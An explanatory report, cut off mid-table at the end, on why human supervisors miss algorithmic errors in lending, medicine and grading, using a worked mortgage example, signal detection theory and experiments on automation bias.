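# When human supervisors miss an algorithm's mistake: costly errors in high-stakes decisions

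## What is a supervisory failure, and how does it turn an error into a wrong?

Banks, courts, hospitals, airlines and welfare offices use algorithms to make or shape decisions about people. They commonly assign a supervisor, such as a loan officer, judge, pilot or detective, who checks the algorithm's output and can override it when it is wrong. An algorithmic error is a wrong output, whatever its source. A supervisory failure occurs when the supervisor does not detect, understand or correct such an error before it does harm. The term describes an outcome and does not imply that the supervisor is to blame.

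In an invented case, Joan Pell, a self-employed electrician, applies for a mortgage on a house she has paid a deposit to reserve. She paid off a car loan in March, but the credit bureau's file still lists it as open. The lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 90%. Because the model counts the car loan among her debts, it estimates her chance at 86% instead of 94%. Her application goes to a loan officer who has forty files to close that day. The officer's screen shows the score, the word "decline" and a button to confirm. Pell's bank statements, which include the final car payment, are two clicks away, but the officer confirms without opening them. The lender writes to Pell that her debts are too high for her income, and the seller finds another buyer. Pell loses her deposit, and the lender loses the interest on a good loan.

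### Where the supervisor stands

Pell's loan officer must approve each case before a decision goes out. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this position a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person. They call a supervisor who monitors a running system, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, a switch. The system carries on by default, and the supervisor steps in only to stop or redirect it. The two arrangements can look nearly the same on a screen, since one may ask for approval and the other offer a few seconds to veto. But if the supervisor falls asleep, actions that need approval don't happen, while actions that are only open to veto go ahead.

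An auditor reviews many decisions afterwards, such as a quarter's refusals, and corrects the system for the future. Baum and Laux distinguish auditing from live monitoring by whether the supervisor can still act before the output takes effect, not by how much time has passed. A lender that holds its refusals overnight for a batch review can still save Pell's house, while a quarterly audit would come too late for Pell but might spare the next applicant with an outdated file.

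Each position has its own weakness. Approving every case is the strongest control and the slowest, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) it becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. Live monitoring depends on attention, which fades, and aggregate review finds individual harm late. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in one of its details, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. For such reasons, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of oversight. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model.

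AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps, make all of these arrangements harder to sustain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would gain nothing by delegating if she approved every item, and an occasional look at the overall pattern would be too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They propose that she write down rules, limits and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise them after inspecting its logs. This leaves the older problem that somebody has to respond well when the agent escalates a case.

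Baum and Laux call someone an "overseer" only if that person has the preparation and the position to intervene, which excludes anyone who clicks "approve" without judgment. By that standard, Pell's officer was a component of the lending process rather than an overseer. This report still calls the officer a supervisor because the lender relied on the officer to catch mistakes.

### Four kinds of algorithmic error

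Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer a notation that helps to locate an error. Let y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and y = 0 for one who would not. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender works from features x, such as income and debt. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with those features repays, and let τ be the lender's threshold, 0.90 in Pell's case. The lender's own standard tells it to approve when p(x) > τ. In practice the lender has only the features on file, x̃, and a model's estimate, p̂, so it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. An output can go wrong in four ways:

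- Bad input data: the file does not match the person, as with Pell's car loan.
- A coding fault: the software does not perform the intended calculation, for instance because it contains the wrong formula for an applicant's ratio of debt to income.
- A misprediction: the data and the code are sound, but the general pattern does not hold for this person.
- A systematic bias: the errors lean the same way for a whole group, as when a model uses past health costs to stand for health needs and so underrates people who received little care.

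Huang and Grote (2026) give a good example of misprediction in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A hospital's model rates a vegan patient as at high risk of chronic fatigue, on the reasonable ground that vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But the patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. The model may be 95% accurate and still be wrong about him, and seeing why takes some medical knowledge.

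These differences affect what a supervisor can fairly be expected to find. Anyone who opens Pell's file can spot the dead loan. A coding fault or a bias may leave each case looking ordinary, so an auditor with a thousand cases is more likely to notice it than an officer with one. Mispredictions are harder to catch. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is 88%, and the lender follows its own standard in refusing her. About 88 of a hundred applicants like her would have repaid, but only evidence that the model did not use could reveal which ones, so a supervisor who lacked that evidence has hardly been careless.

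### Three points of failure

To correct an error, the supervisor has to notice it, understand it and act on it, and can fail at any of these steps.

Pell's officer did not notice. Gaube and colleagues separate two requirements for noticing an error: the information that reveals it must be available, and the supervisor must pick it out. The bank statements were available, but nothing on the screen drew attention to them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and neglect evidence against it, makes such lapses more likely. A supervisor may also be distracted. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver had a television show playing on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*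 (2025) that US investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver watching.

Suppose instead that the officer pauses because 86% looks low for someone with a steady income and no missed payments. The screen doesn't show which figure lowered the score, so the officer guesses that the applicant missed a payment with another lender and confirms the score. Here the supervisor has noticed something odd without understanding its cause. Doctors faced a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. The EDPS reports that many of them did not understand how it worked well enough to challenge it with confidence. Many also lacked the time and the tools, so this is not a pure example of this type of failure.

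In a third version, the officer finds the car payment and knows what is wrong, but overriding the software requires a manager's code, and the manager has gone home. Poland's employment service had a similar problem. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

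What would a supervisor need in order to get past all three points? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions:

- Power to intervene ("causal power"): the supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this test.
- Knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"): the supervisor knows enough about the risk and the remedy, though not necessarily everything.
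- Self-control: the supervisor can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

In their view, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. The table matches the conditions to the points of failure and gives a sign an investigator could use to recognize each.

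| Point of failure | Observable sign | Condition most likely missing |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor does not notice the error | Approval or inaction at the usual pace, with no query or note, although contrary evidence was within reach | Knowledge of the situation, or self-control if attention had lapsed |
| The supervisor notices something odd but not its cause | A pause, a question, a note of doubt, or a remedy aimed at the wrong cause | Knowledge of the situation |
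| The supervisor understands the error but cannot act in time | A correct diagnosis before the harm, such as a written objection or a blocked override, after which the output takes effect anyway | Power to intervene |

Fitting intentions have no separate row because a supervisor who does not want to find errors can fail at any point, whether by not looking, not asking, or keeping quiet about a known error. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who seem weaker on paper. A supervisor who understood an error, had the time and authority to fix it, and let it pass anyway does not fit the three-point scheme well. Such a case needs its own label and can be recognized by a correct diagnosis with no attempt to act on it.

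Finding the signs depends on decent records. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organizations log every override, measure how quickly supervisors react, plant simulated anomalies and audit a sample of decisions, for instance 10%. Even with these records, an officer who confirmed Pell's refusal without comment may have seen nothing, or may have seen the problem and expected trouble for raising it. It takes an interview to tell which, and people's memories of what they noticed are not always reliable. When supervision fails at several points, it seems sensible to classify the case by the earliest failure, since a supervisor who never noticed the error had no occasion to try the override button.

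Overriding more often does not solve the problem by itself, because a supervisor can also replace a correct output with a mistaken decision. Any measure of supervisors therefore has to count both missed errors and wrong overrides. The hit rate is the share of erroneous outputs that the supervisor overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs overridden. A supervisor who overrode every output would score 100% on both.

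### When the loss is also a wrong

Suppose the bureau had instead left a debt out of Pell's file, the officer had approved the loan, and the borrower had defaulted. That would also be a supervisory failure, and it may cost the lender more money than Pell lost. But the lender chose the threshold, spread its risk over thousands of loans, and can fix its own software. If the borrower is unharmed, the damage is mostly financial. Pell's case differs in up to four ways, any one of which can be enough to make a mistake ethically problematic.

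Pell suffered serious harm from a risk that she had not accepted. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that the decision-maker sets the threshold, and so decides how many good applicants it is willing to turn away. Pell qualified under the lender's own rule, so her loss is outside even the risk that the lender had decided to impose. One could argue with some force that the applicant at 88% accepted the risk, because anybody who applies for a loan accepts some chance of an unlucky refusal, and loan officers made mistakes long before they had software. That argument fails for Pell, and it is even weaker for a defendant whose judge consults a risk score (a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or default on a loan), because the defendant did not apply for anything.

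The harm may also fall unfairly across groups. If bureaus were slower to update files from small lenders, and one town's immigrants mostly borrowed from small lenders, those immigrants would receive a disproportionate share of refusals like Pell's. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats objections to such group differences separately from the complaints of individuals, and Huang and Grote observe that a model may perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against one person. The model's statistics are also not enough to determine how the harm is distributed. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that harms have to be assessed in the organization that uses the system. Two branches with the same model could treat the same group quite differently if only one of them phones applicants before refusing them.

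The officer also has no reason to give Pell, having formed no view of her application, and the reason in the lender's letter is false. Huang and Grote tie the demand for reasons to agency, because people need to know enough about a decision to argue their own case. On this view, a decision without reasons can wrong someone even when the output is correct. Critics of a right to explanation answer that explanations are burdensome to provide, that laypeople struggle to use them, and that the demand holds algorithms to a stricter standard than human institutions. Huang and Grote concede a good deal of this. A typical automated explanation describes what change would have led to approval, and it would reveal the error in Pell's case only if it happened to mention her debts. But the criticisms apply mainly to elaborate accounts of how a model works, and much less to telling Pell which debts the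 lender counted.

Finally, Pell may have no recourse, meaning no practical way to have the decision reviewed and reversed. Computer scientists mostly use "recourse" for advice on what an applicant should change to succeed next time, and Freiesleben and colleagues use "contestability" for the review of a mistaken decision. Pell has already paid off her car loan, so advice to pay it off would not help her. Many people in her position would never complain because, as the EDPS notes, they might not know that an automated system was involved. Those who do complain have to find the error themselves, and Huang and Grote point out that the institution may prefer that they don't find it. For bad data, they propose letting applicants confirm that the file is correct and up to date, then running the application again. Trying another lender is a poor substitute for a review, because a lender that buys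 the same bureau file may well refuse her too. An appeal helps only if somebody opens the bank statements, because a reviewer who gets the same score on the same screen will probably confirm it again.

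## How many errors get through a human check?

Signal detection theory explains why a supervisor who catches more errors usually also overturns more correct decisions. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to distinguish electronic signals from noise, and psychologists later applied it to hearing, memory, jury verdicts and factory inspection. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to AI oversight, treating an error in the output as the signal. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

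### Sensitivity and threshold

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as glaucoma will miss some patients and wrongly diagnose some healthy people. If the doctor lowers the cutoff, fewer patients will be missed but more healthy people will be wrongly diagnosed.

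A supervisor has a degree of suspicion instead of a pressure reading. An estimate of 86% may look low for an applicant with Pell's record, but some correct estimates look just as odd. Two things then determine how many errors get through. One is the supervisor's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The other is the threshold, the amount of suspicion the supervisor requires before overriding. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, combines the hit rate, H, with the false-alarm rate, F:

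d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between a supervisor's average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones. A supervisor with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

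The formula helps to separate skill from caution. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the chance of breast cancer exceeds 5%. This radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers, but also sends 20 of every 100 healthy women for further tests. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50. Because d′ barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64, nearly all of the difference comes from the threshold rather than from skill at detecting cancer. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that different thresholds were part of the reason.

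The measure assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both wrong and correct outputs, and that the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width especially doubtful in practice. If the widths differ, d′ changes somewhat with the threshold, and the exact percentages below would change too.

### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a lender's algorithm makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 300 are wrong. A supervisor checks them all, catching 60% of the errors and wrongly flagging 5% of the correct decisions, which gives her a d′ of about 1.9. That is respectable, since *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a reference table from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge psychology unit, marks values above 2 as atypical.

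The reviewer corrects 180 of the algorithm's 300 errors and leaves 120. She also overrides 5% of its 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 485 errors. The lender ends up with 605 wrong decisions, about twice as many as it would have had without her. She is 12 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one, but the algorithm makes about 32 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

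How low would her false-alarm rate have to be for her to do any good? Let π be the share of outputs that are wrong, here 3%. She reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the errors she corrects outnumber the ones she creates:

H × π > F × (1 − π), or F < H × π / (1 − π)

With her hit rate, the limit is 0.60 × 300 / 9,700, or about 1.9%. This means overturning about one in 54 correct decisions, but she overturns one in 20.

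This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but her work may still be worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than a wrong override. She avoids 180 errors but makes 485 wrong overrides, so she breaks even when a missed error is 485/180, or about 2.7, times as harmful. In some jobs the ratio is well above that. In pill dispensing, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. In lending, the harm depends on the direction of the mistake. An override that turns a correct refusal into an approval costs the lender money, while one that turns a correct approval into a refusal wrongly denies another applicant a loan, as happened to Pell.

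An employer who measures only how many errors a supervisor catches will therefore reward supervisors who distrust everything. For tests of workers who check an AI's drafts, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* placing true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, so that a candidate who distrusts everything also loses marks. Overall accuracy is no better a measure, since someone who confirmed all 10,000 outputs without reading them would score 97%.

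### The best threshold

Suppose the supervisor cannot improve her sensitivity, and can only decide how suspicious to be. Let c_M be the harm of missing an error, compared with correcting it, and c_F the harm of a wrong override, compared with leaving the decision alone. Before she opens a file, the odds that the output is wrong are π / (1 − π), or 3 to 97. What she finds in the file multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio: how many times more often such evidence turns up with wrong outputs than with correct ones. Overriding pays when the new odds, multiplied by c_M, exceed c_F. She should therefore override when the likelihood ratio is greater than

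β* = [(1 − π) / π] × [c_F / c_M]

Peh and colleagues use an equivalent formula for checking AI-assisted work. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) also uses one for people working with alarm systems.

We can convert β* into hit and false-alarm rates by measuring suspicion on a scale where correct outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong outputs then average d′, and the best cutoff is d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, β* is 9,700/300, or 32.3, and the cutoff is 0.95 + 1.83 = 2.78. Only about 19% of the wrong outputs and 0.3% of the correct ones score above this cutoff. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, β* falls to 3.2 and the cutoff to 1.57.

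| Policy, with d′ of about 1.9 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Wrong decisions | Total harm if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 0% | 0% | 300 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| The supervisor as described | 60% | 5% | 120 | 485 | 605 | 1,685 |
| Best if the harms are equal | 19% | 0.3% | 243 | 26 | 270 | 2,460 |
| Best if a miss is ten times as harmful | 63% | 5.9% | 111 | 568 | 679 | 1,679 |

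(Rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the totals.)

If a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, even the best policy removes only about 30 of the 300 wrong decisions, which may not justify her salary. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the original supervisor is already within half a percent of the best she could do. Her rates of 60% and 5% imply that she behaves as if a missed error were about 8.6 times as harmful as a wrong override. Whether she is too suspicious therefore depends partly on values and can't be determined from her error counts alone.

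The formula also doesn't specify whose harms to count. A lender that considers only its own lost interest will want a higher threshold than one that also considers Pell's deposit. If nobody sets the ratio openly, it will probably depend on the supervisor's workload and her manager's reactions.

### Why a sensible supervisor lets most rare errors pass

A figure as low as 19% is possible even for a competent person who is trying her best, because errors are rare. Suppose she finds something in a file that is ten times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. The odds of an error rise from 3:97 to 30:97, so the output is still about 76% likely to be correct. If overriding a correct output is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, she should leave it alone. The original supervisor ignores this, and only 180 of her 665 overrides (27%) are justified.

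The supervisor's best policy catches a smaller share of errors as the algorithm becomes more accurate. With the same sensitivity and equal harms, it catches about 42% of errors when one output in ten is wrong, 19% when three in a hundred are, and 7% when one in a hundred is. A low hit rate on a very accurate system therefore doesn't by itself show that the supervisor is lazy or biased.

High stakes can offset rarity. In a screening example from the National Academies, one person in ten has the disease, and the value placed on finding a case is ten times the harm of a false alarm. The rarity and the stakes nearly cancel out, giving a β* of 0.9, so the screener should act even on evidence that barely distinguishes the sick from the healthy.

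Better evidence also reduces wrong decisions. With a d′ of 3 and equal harms, the best policy in the lending example catches 63% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, leaving about 148 wrong decisions instead of 270. A supervisor with a d′ of 1.9 could not match that result at any threshold.

The supervisor may also do better if she doesn't have to choose immediately between confirming and overriding. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to go through all their images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Suppose our supervisor uses her 665 suspicions only to decide which bank statements to open, and from the statements she recognizes 90% of the errors among those cases but wrongly overrides about 5% of the correct outputs. She would then correct 162 errors and make 24 wrong overrides, leaving about 162 wrong decisions. These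 figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the statements containing new information, since looking at the same score for longer would achieve much less.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the supervisor's sensitivity and threshold stay constant across all 10,000 files. Real people tire, and Gaube and colleagues note that humans are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a rising threshold, and they warn that remedies for declining sensitivity would then fail. A manager can tell a rising threshold from declining sensitivity only by looking at false alarms. Our supervisor's hit rate might drop from 60% to 46% over a shift. If she has become more reluctant to intervene, her false-alarm rate also falls, from 5% to about 2.3%, and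 she leaves about 383 wrong decisions, fewer than the 605 she left when fresh. If her sensitivity has declined instead, her false-alarm rate may stay at 5%, which would leave about 647 wrong decisions.

The software can also shift the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and found that an AI's recommendations led them to require less evidence before saying a theme was present. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy changed significantly, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the effect. But the puzzles were very different from reviewing loans, and the participants weren't professional supervisors.

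The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that the supervisor is equally likely to notice every error. Douer and Meyer treat the human and the machine as two detectors whose information is imperfectly correlated, since a second detector with identical information would be redundant. But a loan officer often reads the same faulty file as the algorithm. Suppose that half of the 300 errors come from files that look normal to the supervisor. She overrides those outputs 5% of the time, the same rate as for correct ones. Her overall hit rate falls from 60% to 32.5%, and she misses about 202 errors instead of 120. Concentrating harder would not help her find the 150 errors in the normal-looking files.

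Choosing the best threshold also requires knowing H, F and π, but many supervisors never find out which of their decisions were right. A lender sees whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the true outcome will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify for many oversight decisions. A supervisor in that position can become quicker and more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

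Checking a supervisor's decisions against the algorithm doesn't show how many of its errors she misses. Swets and colleagues insist that the system under test should not influence the record of the truth. If an auditor counts a decision as correct because it matches the algorithm's score, an officer who always clicks "confirm" will have a perfect record. Planted errors avoid this problem because the auditor knows the answer in advance, but small tests give imprecise estimates. If a supervisor catches six of ten planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If she catches all ten, d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes errors from correct outputs, comes out as infinite. Peh and colleagues handle such results by adding half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns ten out of ten into about 95%.

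Finally, the model treats each decision as a separate event, so it counts 200 random errors the same as 200 errors caused by one line of code. But the single fault may harm only one group, and it may also be much easier to find if somebody looks at many cases together.

### One file or a thousand

Suppose 60 of the lender's 300 errors come from a coding fault that counts debts to small lenders twice. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,000 have such debts. The lender would normally refuse 20% of this group, the same rate as for other applicants, but the fault raises the number of refusals from 200 to 260.

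An officer who handles forty files a day sees about four applicants from this group, and the fault adds roughly one refusal to her files every four days. Each applicant affected by the fault appears to have somewhat too much debt, a common reason for refusal. She has little reason to suspect the software unless she adds up the debts herself.

An auditor who sees the quarter's totals can detect a fault far more easily than an officer who judges one file at a time. Among 1,000 applicants with a normal refusal rate of 20%, the number of refusals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13. A total of 260 is 4.7 standard deviations too high, which would almost never happen by chance. In signal detection theory, averaging n independent cases multiplies d′ by the square root of n. If a fault makes each affected file look odd by only a tenth of a standard deviation, d′ is 0.1, and an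 officer with a 5% false-alarm rate who judged one file would notice something wrong about 6% of the time. An auditor who averaged 1,000 such files would have a d′ of about 3.2 and, at the same false-alarm rate, would detect the fault about 94% of the time.

People who see individual cases can miss even a dramatic drop in an AI's accuracy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), doctors and final-year medical students used an AI whose accuracy fell in stages from 90% to zero. Only 12.5% mentioned a decline before the researchers asked about it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions at scale. Gaube and colleagues likewise observe that some signs of trouble appear only when many cases are viewed together.

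The auditor still has to separate the customers of small lenders from the rest to see the pattern. Across all 10,000 applicants, the fault raises refusals from 2,000 to 2,060, an increase of only 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But an auditor who compares fifty groups each quarter and investigates every refusal count more than two standard deviations above the expected number can expect about one false alarm a quarter, even if the software is perfect. The auditor, too, therefore has to choose a threshold, though a fault as large as this one would stand out even under a much stricter one.

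Refusals might also have risen for good reason, for example if a factory had closed in a town where many people borrow from small lenders. A high total therefore doesn't prove a fault, and someone has to open a sample of files and work through the debts by hand. The total doesn't show which 60 of the 260 applicants the lender should have approved, so the lender has to correct the code and run all 260 applications again. This kind of audit would not have found Pell's car loan, because one outdated entry makes no visible difference to a quarter's refusals.

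## What do experiments show about why supervisors miss errors?

The lending example assumed a supervisor who catches 60% of errors. Experimenters can measure the share people catch because they plant the errors themselves, and they can change one condition at a time to find out why people miss them. Most of these experiments last a single session and put no real patient or applicant at risk, so the percentages may differ in a real hospital or bank.

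### An AI that fails while doctors are using it

In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors overlooked an AI's decline to zero accuracy while classifying recorded heart sounds. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors) judged whether each of forty recordings was normal or abnormal. All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had scripted its recommendations to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

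The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors, close to the figure assumed for the lender's reviewer. They did not accept every recommendation even in the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time. Their 81% accuracy there means that they overrode between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one error.

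Asking people to judge each recording before they saw the AI's answer did not help. Half of the participants did this and could then revise their answer, on the theory that people who have already formed a view are harder to sway. In the last block, this group scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer straight away. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as at the start, so they could hear the difference well enough, but some of them then changed correct answers to wrong ones.

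Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

Several features of the study limit how well its results apply to a clinic. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient to examine or medical history to read. The AI's performance collapsed within forty cases and always in the same order, whereas a real malfunction might be slower, subtler or intermittent. In the last block, we can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations from that of the mismatched sounds and pictures. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make the task harder in practice, which seems likely, but they did not test this.

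### Looking less closely

Supervisors may miss errors because they expect the machine to find the problem and stop searching for it themselves. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues looked for this by tracking the eyes of ten people reading mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the readers first worked unaided and six weeks later used a commercial AI that outlines suspicious areas. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the readers came from Britain's national breast screening program and had a median of 14 years' experience.

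The readers looked only slightly less closely at the cancers that the AI had missed. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. A drop of about 5% in visual effort seems unlikely to have nearly halved detection by itself. Many readers probably saw the tumor and took the lack of an outline as a sign that it was harmless.

False alarms from the AI did much less damage. On healthy cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. Readers can examine and dismiss a spot that the AI has wrongly outlined, but nothing prompts them to look when an outline is missing. However, this was a small pilot with an unusually high share of AI failures, and every reader completed the unaided round first.

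Directing attention this way helps when the AI is right. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions.

### The pull of the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number or verdict one sees and adjust it too little. If anchoring were the main reason supervisors miss errors, they would do better to form their own view before seeing the algorithm's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged a series of fictitious defendants, and wrong AI advice distorted their judgments more when they saw it before deciding than when they saw it afterwards.

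That is hard to reconcile with the heart-sound experiment, where judging first did not help. The two tasks differ in many ways, and no study has established which difference matters. Forming a view first may protect only people who trust that view. A murmur can be faint, and participants who had read that the AI was 96% accurate had some reason to think they had misheard.

People can also anchor on their own first answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked the output of a panel of three AI agents, in which researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. At those rates, overriding every output they disagreed with would reduce mistakes only if more than about 19% of the panel's outputs were wrong. But the experts seldom changed their own ratings, whether the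 panel was wrong (21% of ratings) or right (17%). Keeping one's own rating is sensible when the panel is wrong but can mean ignoring good advice when it is right, although some of the ratings kept in that case may have needed no change.

### Doubting oneself before the machine

In the heart-sound experiment, the people who judged first became less confident in their initial answers over the session, even though those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence had fallen measurably by the third block, while participants' trust in the AI did not fall measurably until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgment instead of the AI's. The evidence for this is mostly the timing, because confidence and trust fell by almost the same amount over the whole session, about a third of a point on five-point scales.

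*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined self-doubt more directly by having trainee radiologists reassess mammograms after seeing an AI's output and give reasons for any change. When trainees changed only their confidence and kept the BI-RADS category (the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks), the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed the category, the reasons were more mixed, and sometimes the AI had flagged something they had overlooked.

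If self-doubt matters, inexperienced people should be easier to mislead. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern among 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, which gave them reason to trust it. They then read 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion. The table shows the share of mammograms they categorized correctly.

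| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to protect readers fully from the AI's false marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable when they read them alone, but only 23% when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, though, and each percentage comes from thirty readings.

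None of this shows that people defer to machines in particular, since a colleague might sway them just as easily. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise, with a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong by 3 points. It was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the student deserved an 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the student deserved a 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the others read that an AI had. The teachers then entered their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from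 the grade the student deserved.

| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

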